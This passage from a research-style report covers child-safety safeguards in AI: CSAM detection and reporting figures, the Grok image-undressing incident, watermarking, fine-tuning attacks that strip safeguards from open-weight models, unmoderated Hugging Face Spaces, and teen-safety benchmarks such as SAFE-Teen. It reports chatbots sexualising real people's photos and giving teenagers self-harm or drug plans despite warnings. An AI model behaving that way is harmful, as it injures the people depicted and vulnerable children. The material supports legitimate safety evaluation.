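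The praise for OpenAI's card comes largely from people who had asked for such a card. François and Mitchell signed both articles, and François is ROOST's founding president. But they are right that no rival has published comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's classifier is unusually biased or merely the first to have its bias measured publicly.

### Warnings and suspensions

OpenAI added warning screens to ChatGPT in November. When its systems detect an attempt to find or create abuse material, ChatGPT stops the conversation, explains the harm and the consequences, and points the user to specialist help for stopping this behaviour. Business Standard reports that the warning also covers AI-generated material. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations may lead to longer suspensions, account closure and reports to the authorities.

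The suspension terms are less definite than the announcement suggested. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* found that OpenAI's help pages don't specify a standard 24-hour suspension, only that the company may suspend an account in some cases. Users can appeal. The measures cover personal accounts on the web and in the mobile apps, but not voice mode, the desktop apps, or business and school workspaces.

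They are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier policy. In September 2025 the company said that it reported all instances of CSAM to NCMEC, including requests for it, and immediately banned the accounts. A warning followed by a one-day pause is much milder. The two policies are consistent if OpenAI reserves the warning for uncertain or less serious cases, such as a typed request with no upload. The risk of false alarms favours a warning in those cases, because losing ChatGPT for a day harms an innocent person far less than a permanent ban and a police report. But a warning also alerts real offenders, who can then be more careful or go elsewhere.

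OpenAI drew on advice from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, and from Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania, among others. Scanlan's team had evaluated a chatbot that the foundation and the IWF put on Pornhub's UK site, where it appeared whenever someone searched for terms linked to child abuse. These searches fell during the trial, but there was no comparison group, so other changes on the site could explain part of the fall, and some people may have searched elsewhere. The message appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 490 visits to the foundation's helpline website, roughly one for every 5,700 appearances. It seems more likely to interrupt people than to bring them into treatment.

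A chatbot conversation differs from a search on a pornography site, so OpenAI will need its own evidence on warnings. It could compare accounts whose scores just triggered a warning with accounts whose scores just missed triggering one, and count how many in each group tried again. This comparison would not include attempts on other companies' products. Companies share signals about suspected exploitation through Lantern, a programme that OpenAI has joined, and they might use it to find out whether people warned by one service turn up on another.

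### What the detection counts measure

In the first year after it signed the 2024 principles, Anthropic detected and reported 859 images that users had uploaded to its own services. Its later figures are much higher. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, a period that overlaps with that first year by three months. In the second half, Anthropic reported 5,005. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic submitted 15,079 reports, of which 12,614 came from hash matches, 2,018 from a classifier for new material, and 193 from other signs of exploitation such as grooming. (The three categories fall 254 short of the total.)

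Part of this rise comes from better detection. Anthropic described only hash matching in the first half of 2025 and had added classifiers by the second half. Classifiers can't explain most of the rise, because hash matches alone in early 2026 were about 20 times the total count a year before. More users, more uploads and longer hash lists could have contributed. The 2026 figure counts reports, while the earlier ones count files, and one report can cover several files.

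OpenAI's reports grew even faster, to about 80 times as many in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, according to a *Wired* article that MediaPost cites. ROOST argues that hotlines' totals reflect how hard companies look and how consistently they report. It expects those totals to rise as more companies get good tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same. A low count can therefore mean that a company isn't looking hard or reporting consistently, and thousands of registered companies report little or nothing.

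Amazon's published figures show how much the accuracy of CSAM reports depends on the detection method. In its photo storage service, where staff verify each hash match, it reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025. Hotlines sent the company 676 notices of possible CSAM, of which 595 (88%) were correct. The loose automated scans of Amazon's training data were correct about 0.4% of the time. Because the three kinds of report differ so much, a combined total would be misleading.

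### From confirmed abuse to new tests

Once reviewers have confirmed a case, the developer can add it to its tests. A typed conversation can go in almost unchanged after staff remove anything that identifies the user or a child. Staff then write variations in other words and languages and keep some of them as a held-out test.

The company can't keep uploaded abuse images for testing, but it can still test how its service handles them. For example, staff can add the hash of a harmless picture to a test copy of the hash list and upload that picture with the kind of request that offenders made. The service should block the request, send the case to a reviewer and prepare a report. If the chatbot describes the picture instead, staff have found a fault in the connection between the upload check and the model without handling anything illegal.

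Classifiers also need to adapt quickly to new kinds of abuse, but a traditional classifier needs thousands of labelled examples to recognise a new category. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes open-weight models that instead read a written policy each time they judge a message. A company that discovers a new kind of abusive role play can add a paragraph to its policy the same day. These models are slower and seem better suited to judging messages that a faster classifier has already picked out.

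#### Releasing in stages

Staged release means opening a product to a small group first, so that the developer can fix flaws while few people can exploit them. Suppose a service expects 10 million requests a day, one in 100,000 requests is an attempt at abuse, and the safeguards fail on a tenth of those attempts. If the service launched to everyone at once, it would face 100 attempts on the first day and fail to stop about 10 of them.

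If a service opened to a random 1% of users and received one misuse attempt a day, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success within two weeks would be 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%. A developer that found the failure could repair it before the wide launch. False alarms would also be manageable at this scale. With 100,000 requests a day, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce about 100 flags, few enough for a small team to review.

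The choice of early users matters as much as their number. Companies often begin with staff and trusted business customers, who are good at finding bugs but very unlikely to include anyone trying to abuse a child. Finding no abuse at that stage is therefore weak evidence about how the public will use the service. A random sample of ordinary users gives better evidence, though an offender who learns that a feature exists may try hard to get into the sample.

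### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, X, xAI's social network, made it much easier to edit other people's posted pictures with the Grok chatbot. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request, and Grok would publish the altered picture in the same public thread. Many people asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. Some of the people in the photographs were children.

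The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. From this it estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, of which around 23,000 appeared to show children. The figure for children corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so it could be off by a fifth in either direction by chance. The *New York Times* estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The two estimates cover different periods and people. Neither is a count of illegal material, and the Center's includes images of people in swimwear. The IWF reported that its analysts had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok.

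This abuse was common, which made it easier to detect than rare abuse. The group estimated that about one image in 200 sexualised a child. The hypothetical classifier from earlier, which catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones, would have flagged about 20,700 of these images and 4,600 innocent ones, so about four in five flags would have been correct. Checking images before Grok posted them could have stopped most of the abusive ones. A trial with 1% of users would have made the problem obvious within hours.

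X said that it removed illegal content and permanently suspended the accounts responsible. That policy is reasonable for a site where users post their own pictures, but it is poorly suited to a case where the company's own system makes and publishes the picture, because the person in the photograph has already been harmed by the time anyone is suspended.

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but didn't make any request safer. Five days later it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers, and that it would block the creation of such images in places where they were illegal. Reuters reporters then asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not agreed. It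 still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second. Everyone pictured was an adult, so the test doesn't show how Grok would have treated a picture of a child.

Governments responded quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter that week. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

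### Provenance signals and the search for real victims

OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* notes that synthetic images strain the resources of police looking for real victims. A provenance signal can help police decide where to look first.

The simplest kind is metadata, which is information stored inside the file. Several companies, including OpenAI, follow Content Credentials, a standard developed by an industry coalition. The generator writes a short record of which system made the file and when, computes a digital fingerprint of the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody has changed the picture or the record, so forging a record is difficult.

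A record of an image's origin is easy to lose when it is stored in the metadata. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many websites and messaging apps strip metadata from every picture to save space or protect privacy. Most images therefore arrive without a record, even when nobody meant to hide where they came from.

A watermark is part of the picture itself. The generator makes changes too small for people to notice, and a detector reads them back. Imagine a watermark that carries a code of 48 ones and zeros. In a picture without it, each position matches the code by chance half the time. If the detector requires at least 41 matches, the chance that it wrongly reports a watermark is

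Σₖ₌₄₁⁴⁸ C(48, k) / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.0000003,

or about three in 10 million. The code can still survive damage to seven positions, for instance from ordinary compression. A stricter rule would make false reports rarer but would miss more damaged pictures.

That low error rate matters because the worst mistake for police is to dismiss a photograph of a real child as a fake. Suppose investigators have 700 real photographs of unidentified children. A classifier that wrongly labels 2% of real photographs as AI-generated would push 14 of them to the back of the queue. The watermark detector would almost certainly push back none, but the classifier also works on files whose makers added no watermark. Police could reasonably use it to choose which images to examine first, as long as they still examine the rest.

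Besides showing that an image is AI-generated, a watermark can identify the system that made it. The company that runs that system may have a record of the account used, which would give police a lead on the person who made the image.

Even a reliable signal proves only that AI had a part in the file. An offender may have altered a photograph of a real child or produced new images of a survivor whom police know from earlier cases. Both cases involve a real victim. A missing signal proves even less, because the picture may have lost its metadata or come from a model that adds no watermark. Companies also don't label most AI-generated files as AI-generated when they report them to NCMEC. For images made on their own services, they could close part of that gap by passing on information already in their records.

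## Openly released models and the sites that host them

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control it would have over a running service. The remaining protections are the safeguards it trained into the model before release and whatever rules hosting sites are willing to enforce.

### What changes when the weights are public

Some open image models come with a safety classifier that checks each picture for explicit content. It is a separate program, so people who run the model on their own computers can leave it out. Refusals are part of the model's weights and take slightly more work to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open models, reports that AISI has confirmed that training on a few dozen examples can undo a model's safeguards within minutes.

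Nobody can take back a released model. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face more than 5,000 models that Civitai had banned. People had used them to make nonconsensual sexual images of real people.

Kale and colleagues write that most AI-generated abuse material, and most models that offenders have optimised for making it, derive from open-source models. They give no count, and Grok, a closed service, also produced a great deal of harmful imagery in January 2026. But their claim fits the evidence on adult content. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), sexual AI videos come disproportionately from a small number of models, and people get altered versions of those models largely through a few platforms, including Civitai. If the same holds for abuse material, decisions by a few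 developers and hosts matter a lot.

### Training a model to resist harmful fine-tuning

Researchers have tried to make models that are hard to fine-tune for one purpose but easy to fine-tune for others, which they call immunisation. Suppose a developer wants to stop people from teaching its image model to imitate Van Gogh. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on Van Gogh's paintings, as an attacker would, and measures how well the copy has learned the style. It then adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning would work less well, checks that the model can still draw everything else, and repeats the process many times.

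In outline, the developer looks for parameters θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

L_ok(θ) − λ · L_harm(A(θ))

Here L_ok is the model's error on ordinary tasks, A(θ) is a copy of the model that the simulated attacker has fine-tuned, and L_harm is that copy's error on the forbidden task. λ sets how much weight the developer gives to resistance relative to ordinary performance. The developer tries to make L_harm large despite the simulated attacker's efforts to reduce it.

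#### How researchers measure resistance

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set three requirements for model immunization in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. The model must still do its normal job, harmless users must still be able to adapt it, and attackers must have no feasible way to turn it into a useful harmful model. To test the third requirement, researchers attack a protected and an unprotected model in the same way and compare the results.

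An invented example shows why "any feasible method" matters. After fine-tuning, an unprotected model imitates the painter in 80% of its pictures and the protected model in 20%, so the defence seems to work. A different attack then raises the protected model's rate to 76%. Attackers can try as many methods as they like and keep the best result, so 76% is the better measure of the model's resistance.

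#### Results from 2025 and 2026

*GIFT* (2025) describes a method for image models that resisted several kinds of fine-tuning better than two earlier methods. The method blocked subjects including sexual content, and the model could still generate safe ones. Li and colleagues then tested four other methods, mainly on image generators and image classifiers. They kept the forbidden subject the same but changed one aspect of the attack each defence had been trained to resist.

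The protection weakened substantially. In many cases the protected model relearned the forbidden ability nearly as well as an unprotected one, and in some cases at least as quickly. GIFT was not among the four, so it may be sturdier, but its published results come from the team that built it. Like a chatbot that its developer has repaired on a fixed set of prompts, the protected model has learned to resist one attacker but not attackers in general.

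Language models have done no better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal representations. It tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack and kept the most harmful result. It counted a result only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model may comply with every request without giving useful help.

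A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied more fully and were more specific and convincing. Under the worst attack, every model scored above 0.74, including five versions of one model that other researchers had trained specifically to withstand attacks. The test covered general harms, not child abuse, but the attacks removed ordinary refusals, which developers also rely on for child safety.

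Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers often report their defences surviving thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences last several hundred when other teams attack them. A developer that wants to rely on one of these methods should therefore have another team try to break it.

Unlearning doesn't solve the problem because it often only suppresses a model's knowledge. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten examples has broken leading unlearning methods.

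### Why abuse imagery is a harder case

The Van Gogh defence is built by simulating an attack that fine-tunes the model on Van Gogh's paintings. A developer that wanted to block fine-tuning on CSAM in the same way would need CSAM, which it cannot legally hold. US hotlines are allowed to train models on the material, so one could in principle run the simulated attack on its own computers. But the attack would produce a working model deliberately fine-tuned on abuse images. Lawyers would have to decide whether a hotline is allowed to create such a model, even if nobody ever used it to generate an image.

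A defence must also prevent fine-tuning a model on both children and adult content, while still allowing fine-tuning on either subject alone. An illustrator may want to fine-tune a model on pictures of children for a storybook, and a maker of lawful adult content may want to fine-tune the same model on that material. Kale and colleagues describe methods that obstruct only the joint fine-tuning as largely unexplored.

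A developer could avoid both problems by releasing a model that can't generate any adult content and resists learning to. It could build and test this defence lawfully, using legal pornography and no illegal images. Makers of lawful adult content would lose a tool, and the defence would have to work much better than the ones Li and colleagues tested. It also wouldn't stop someone from fine-tuning the model directly on abuse images unless resistance to learning adult content carried over to abuse images, which nobody has shown.

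Researchers who can't control the model have also tried protecting photographs by adding changes too small to see, which are meant to make editing software fail. Australian police and Monash University have worked on this for pictures of children. Kale and colleagues cite research showing that simple processing can defeat such protection. Testing the protection on children's photographs is also a problem, because the tester would have to attempt the abusive edit.

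### What a developer can do before release

The most useful step is to test the model in the form an offender would use. The developer removes the filters from a copy, has its staff fine-tune away the refusals, and repeats the safety tests. For a language model, those tests can include exploitation text. For an image model, staff can fine-tune on legal adult content and then run both halves of Thorn's proxy test. The unaltered model's score describes what ordinary users will see, but it is a poor guide to what an offender could get from the model.

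According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models report no tests of altered versions. The only exception it identifies is gpt-oss, which OpenAI reported attacking through fine-tuning before release. The paper warns that without such tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good only when the unaltered model is tested.

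Cost is a weak excuse for skipping these tests on smaller models. *TamperBench* uses nine attacks with 40 settings each, or 360 trials per model. Hossain and colleagues ran that kind of search mostly on models with up to 8 billion parameters and also tried models with 32 and 70 billion. Developers of the largest open models would have to run fewer trials, and they should publish how many they ran, since an attack that fails after five attempts is weak evidence that the model can resist it.

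Unlike refusal training, filtering the training data leaves nothing for a user to switch back on, because the model never learned the material. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering harmful topics prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly than other methods, though it calls the whole set of techniques immature. That evidence comes from text, and filtered image models remain open to fine-tuning. A total filter does stop people who only write prompts. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier image model trained without any pictures of people, which testers could not get to draw a person, but few users would want a model with that limitation.

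Developers can also build a watermark into an open model's weights, but users can try to remove it by fine-tuning. Kale and colleagues want researchers to develop models whose output gets sharply worse if someone removes the watermark. That would not prevent abuse, but it would make convincing images without a watermark harder to produce.

Finally, a developer can keep the weights private and offer the model through its own service. Unlike the others, this decision can be reversed. The developer can publish the weights later, after seeing how people tried to misuse the model, but it can't take back weights it has already published.

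### What hosting platforms do

Most people get open models from a hosting platform, which can refuse to host a model or delete it. Hugging Face, for example, prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Kale and colleagues describe enforcement across the industry as uneven and say platforms tend to remove models after someone flags them instead of evaluating them first.

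Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that in July 2025 the publication asked the company about tools for making sexual deepfakes of teenage celebrities. A spokesperson encouraged people to report such content but did not answer when asked whether Hugging Face looked for it. After Transformer sent links to the models, the company removed some of them but not all. A system that relies on reports needs outsiders who are willing to search for abusive models, and the people most likely to find them are those who want to use them.

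Civitai and Invoke told Thorn that they had nothing to stress-test, but users often upload models that have had no safety testing. If the platform doesn't test them, probably nobody will. Invoke can monitor prompts because people run models on its service, but a platform can't monitor prompts to a model someone has downloaded.

#### Lists of known models

According to Kale and colleagues, platforms that do their own searches for abuse models report using hash lists. These platforms block an upload if its hash matches that of a model known to be optimised for CSAM. The hashes match only exact copies, so they miss a model that has been changed even slightly. Kale and colleagues list hashes that tolerate small changes as future work.

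Compiling the list can require staff to visit dark-web sites devoted to child abuse, which exposes them to legal risk and to the abuse material.

Even exact matching would be more useful if platforms shared their lists of banned files. Civitai had the files of the 5,000 models it banned, so a shared list would have let Hugging Face catch any that users re-uploaded unchanged. Kale and colleagues recommend that hosts agree on common rules and enforcement. Financial pressure also affects bans. 404 Media reported that Civitai acted under pressure from payment companies, and a platform that doesn't depend on those companies for the same content may not face that pressure.

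#### Checks at upload

A platform could instead examine each model when a user uploads it. The probing and weight-reading methods that MIT and AISI researchers developed suit this because neither generates images. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes combining several such checks into one audit, which its designers have not yet tested in controlled experiments.

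*LoRAShield* (2025) addresses the misuse of harmless adaptors. Someone might share an adaptor trained on their own portraits, and a stranger might use it to make sexual images of them. The owner names the subjects the adaptor should never produce, and the platform edits the file to block them before sharing it. Like concept erasure, the edit needs no example images. Given how other safeguards in public weights have fared, it would probably deter casual users more than determined ones.

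### What AI Forensics found on Hugging Face

Many people lack the skill or the motivation to remove a model's safeguards (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Hosted tools make the skill unnecessary. Hugging Face offers "Spaces", free demonstrations that anyone can run in a web browser, and had about 1.5 million of them in July 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an investigation of these tools for the non-profit AI Forensics, was published that month.

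In one study, researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and had a language model read the code of those that make images or video, looking for safeguards. Of nearly 500 Spaces, 3% showed signs of checking their output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. The review could have missed checks done by outside services that a Space calls.

The researchers then tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face's default ranking put first. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress the person. Seven complied. The researchers did not try to get around refusals, so the other two may also be capable of doing so. The sample is small, but these were prominent tools, so the results are a good indication of what a casual visitor would find.

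To find out what people wanted, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which returned an error message instead of an image. They did not advertise the Spaces for sexual use, and they logged only the submitted text and pictures, not account details or IP addresses. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages.

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
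|---|---|---|
| All requests | – | 1,081 |
| Sexual requests | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Sexual requests targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

About 6.7% of the sexual requests involved children, or about 4.9% of all requests. Of the people whom users wanted to undress or sexualise, 95% were women. Recognisable people such as celebrities appeared in only 3.6% of requests. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other people were real.

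Bouchaud and Semenzin treat 73% as a lower bound because they had not marketed their Spaces for sexual content. This reasoning is only partly convincing, since free tools without filters may attract an unusual share of such requests. People who want to remove a background from a photograph can use ChatGPT, while people whom ChatGPT has refused have a reason to look elsewhere. A user who kept getting an error may also have rephrased the request several times and been counted more than once. The figure therefore describes only the traffic to these decoys and cannot be generalized to all Hugging Face users.

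A language model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand but published no error rate. Even if a quarter of the requests labelled sexual were mislabelled, more than half of all requests would still be sexual. The count of 53 requests involving minors is less reliable, because age is difficult to judge and a few mistakes would change the count noticeably.

#### How Hugging Face and governments responded

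Hugging Face told the news agency AFP that it took the report seriously and would act on the gaps it identified, according to ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026). The company disputed that its lack of moderation was "systemic" and said the study's methods produced false positives. The objection about false positives could be a fair criticism of the code review, but it is a weaker answer to the seven models that undressed a person on request.

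In a letter of 30 July published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face for details by 20 August. The letter cites reports that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools adopt safeguards, and that it considered filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform technically impossible. Spaces run code written by many different people, so a single filter for all of them may indeed be hard to build.

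Testing an app hosted on Hugging Face, called a Space, is much easier than filtering everything people do with it. On 5 August, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce non-consensual intimate images. The prototype found such apps among Hugging Face's Spaces. The company could test only the most-used 1% of its 1.5 million Spaces, which would take 150,000 pictures at ten per Space. The test can use an AI-generated adult, so it's legal in the US, and an image editor that undresses an adult on a plain request has probably learned no rule that would protect a child. Hugging Face could also delete posts on its site that rank undressing services, which Bouchaud and Semenzin found there. Removing them needs no new technology.

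France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). An EU ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or CSAM has applied since 2 December 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that the ban covers both systems designed for this purpose and systems without reasonable safeguards against it.

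It's less clear what the ban means for a site that hosts other people's models. Dotekomanie's *EU chce zakázat AI svlékací aplikace* (2026), a Czech report on the study, notes that such bans mainly target finished apps, while the underlying models can stay online, where anyone can use them to build new apps. On the first day, the Commission sent questions about undressing apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to the Romanian report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*. Hugging Face was not among the recipients. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

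### The case for open release

Much of the research in this field depends on open models. The experiments on filtering children out of training data, detecting abuse adaptors and resisting fine-tuning all needed access to model weights, which companies with closed models don't give outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that these companies often adopt safety practices that others developed on open models.

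*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions on open models are misdirected. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models, and researchers have used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as the open model Llama-2. Limiting the release of weights would leave that weakness in place. This is correct, but a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data, test the resulting model and shut it down. Hossain and colleagues point out that some harmful training data gets past such checks, but the developer of an open model can't run them at all on people who fine-tune the released weights.

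Defenders of open-source AI also argue that a platform only hosts models and isn't responsible for what people do with them, Dotekomanie reports. Writing about deepfake pornography in *Teen Vogue*, Hugging Face executives said that "responsibility lies with society as a whole". AI Forensics answers that a platform that hosts many of these tools and bans their use in its own rules should enforce those rules. The hosting argument is strongest for a file that someone downloads and alters at home, and much weaker for a Space, where the platform provides the page, and often the computing power, that turns a photograph into a nude.

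Withholding a new model can still limit abuse even though offenders already have older models on their computers, because new models can add abilities. The IWF links the jump in AI-generated abuse videos in 2025 to the release of open video models, which gave offenders an ability that their older image models lacked.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats wide access to powerful models as a real contribution to research, but asks developers who release them to invest in safeguards that survive modification. It acknowledges that these safeguards are at an early stage, and results from Li's and Hossain's teams suggest that developers can't yet build them. Until they can, the risk of releasing a model depends largely on what it does. A model that only recognises objects in pictures is of little use to an offender, but anyone who downloads a model that realistically edits photographs of people could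 misuse it on photographs of children, and its developer has no proven way to prevent this.

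## Testing how models treat children and other vulnerable users

Most stress-testing assumes a user who wants the model to do harm. A child who opens a chatbot may only want company or help with homework, but a reply can still cause harm that nobody intended. The model might drift into romantic talk, give advice on self-harm, encourage a lonely child to rely on it instead of on friends, or respond badly when the child mentions abuse. These failures often build up over a long conversation in which each reply looks harmless.

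The standard for passing a test also changes when the user is a child. A refusal nearly always passes a misuse test, but it can be the wrong response to a child who needs help. If a 14-year-old writes that her uncle's visits make her feel sick and that she'd rather not say why, a model fails if it declines to discuss the subject or treats her message as ordinary nausea and suggests ginger tea. Graders have to look for what the model left out, which is harder than spotting a prohibited output.

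Tests also have to assess the whole reply, because harmful advice can follow a warning. In 2025, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky activity but then gave them detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). Software that only checked for a warning would have passed many of those replies.

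### What a good reply to a disclosure contains

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed published criteria. Researchers at Stanford University and the evaluation company Vals AI built the test with 12 clinicians. Its 22 criteria cover urgent danger, medical and therapeutic boundaries, and the relationship between the teenager and the AI.

When a teenager may be at risk from another person, the chatbot should acknowledge the worry without blaming the teenager, check for immediate danger, and suggest a way to get protection that the teenager could realistically use. It shouldn't leave the teenager to confront an abuser or rescue someone else alone.

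This rules out some advice that sounds safe. "Tell your parents" helps most children, but it could be dangerous for a child whose parent is the abuser, or whose parents would take the uncle's side. The criteria require the chatbot to work around adults who are unsafe or unavailable, for example by helping the child think of a teacher or another relative.

### Benchmarks for young users

The first benchmarks for minors mostly checked whether a model refused. For *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) studied how students used, and sometimes misused, a chatbot at a middle school. They then wrote test questions by hand and tried them on six models under different system prompts. The models differed substantially in how well they followed the child-safety rules.

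*Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) separated children aged 7 to 12 from adolescents aged 13 to 17, and found critical deficiencies in models including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The split makes sense because a frank answer about contraception might suit a 16-year-old but not an 8-year-old. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the methods are now more useful than the scores.

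How much a model protects a child depends partly on whether it has any sign that the user is a child. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models on questions typical of children aged 7 to 11, asked with no sign of the user's age, with hints that a child was asking, and with the age stated. A grading model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Hints raised the scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%.

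The models could give children better answers than they gave by default. A developer that tests only with the age stated will overestimate how well its model treats a child who never mentions their age. Arif and colleagues also simulated longer conversations, in which quality fell by as much as 0.96 points, nearly a quarter of the scale. Safety also varied across languages and countries.

#### How SAFE-Teen works

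A teenager's reaction to a reply can change everything that follows, and most earlier benchmarks held it fixed or scored only one answer. Mock and colleagues varied it in four steps:

1. A clinician writes a scenario: the teenager's age and circumstances, an opening message, facts that may come out later, and what a safe reply would include. A second clinician checks it.
2. A language model plays the teenager and talks to the chatbot for up to 20 exchanges.
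3. When the chatbot offers help, sets a limit or asks about something the teenager hasn't revealed, the software copies the conversation. It continues each copy with a different reaction, such as accepting the help or turning it down.
4. Another language model grades the chatbot on each criterion that applies, as a pass, a partial pass or a failure.

Because the copies are identical up to the split, the researchers can attribute any consistent difference afterwards to the teenager's reaction.

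The researchers wrote 106 scenarios, expanded them into 983 versions, and ran these on 18 chatbots for a total of 32,555 conversations. In about half, they used a system prompt to tell the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 and to instruct it to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, and avoid romantic role play and emotional dependence. They based the prompt on OpenAI's published rules for under-18s.

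| What the graders checked | Failures without the teen prompt | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic and sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt worked best where it could name a behaviour to avoid. It didn't make models better at noticing possible warning signs, such as a joke about not needing next year's timetable. In conversations where self-harm came up, the rate of failure to respond properly stayed close to 75%.

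Some of the improvement is also less substantial than it appears in the table. On emotional dependence, partial passes rose from 42% without the prompt to 67% with it, while full passes rose from about 4% to about 18%.

The overall failure rates are higher than the rate for a typical conversation because each scenario had about nine versions, and a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any of them. If a chatbot failed independently in 6% of conversations, it would fail at least one version in nine about 43% of the time. When the researchers compared individual versions in which the teenager accepted or declined help, failure rates were 20% to 24% without the prompt and about 13% with it. These lower figures are better for estimating how often teenagers get a bad reply, though the overall rates are a fairer test of whether a chatbot can cope with the different ways a teenager might react.

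Failure rates also varied widely between chatbots. Without the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.4%. With it, rates ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers accessed all the chatbots through APIs, so the scores do not reflect any filters that a company adds to its own app.

#### When the teenager pushes back

Refusals weakened when the simulated teenager applied emotional pressure. Without the teen prompt, failures rose by about 12 percentage points on both substance misuse and diagnosing mental health conditions. With it, they rose by 4 points on substance misuse and 10 on diagnosis. A test that stopped at the chatbot's first refusal would have missed these increases.

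Turning down outside help had its largest effect on emotional dependence, where failures rose by 17.6 points without the prompt and by 1.6 points with it.

The researchers also looked at the reasoning text that nine of the chatbots recorded before replying. Replies failed 66% of the time when that text showed no recognition of the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but included only some of the necessary steps, and 14% when it included all of them. Mock and colleagues point out that the cases where a model spotted the risk may have been easier. Even so, training a model only to recognise distress probably won't improve its replies much.

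In 6% of cases the reasoning identified the risk but put off a required step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help. Graders failed 68% of those replies. Some of these grades are debatable. A counsellor who repeats a helpline number after every refusal may drive the child away, though dropping the subject may mean missing a chance to help. The criteria favour raising the subject again, which seems right for suicide risk but less obviously right for a teenager who doesn't want to see a therapist about exam stress.

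### Does a simulated child behave like a real one?

It would be unethical to test an unproven chatbot on suicidal children, so testers use simulations, but language models are not naturally good at playing people in distress. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle mental-health risk, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, lingered on pleasantries and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers had to instruct them to match a persona's tone and to leave if the conversation stopped being useful. Many then left in apparent frustration, as real users do.

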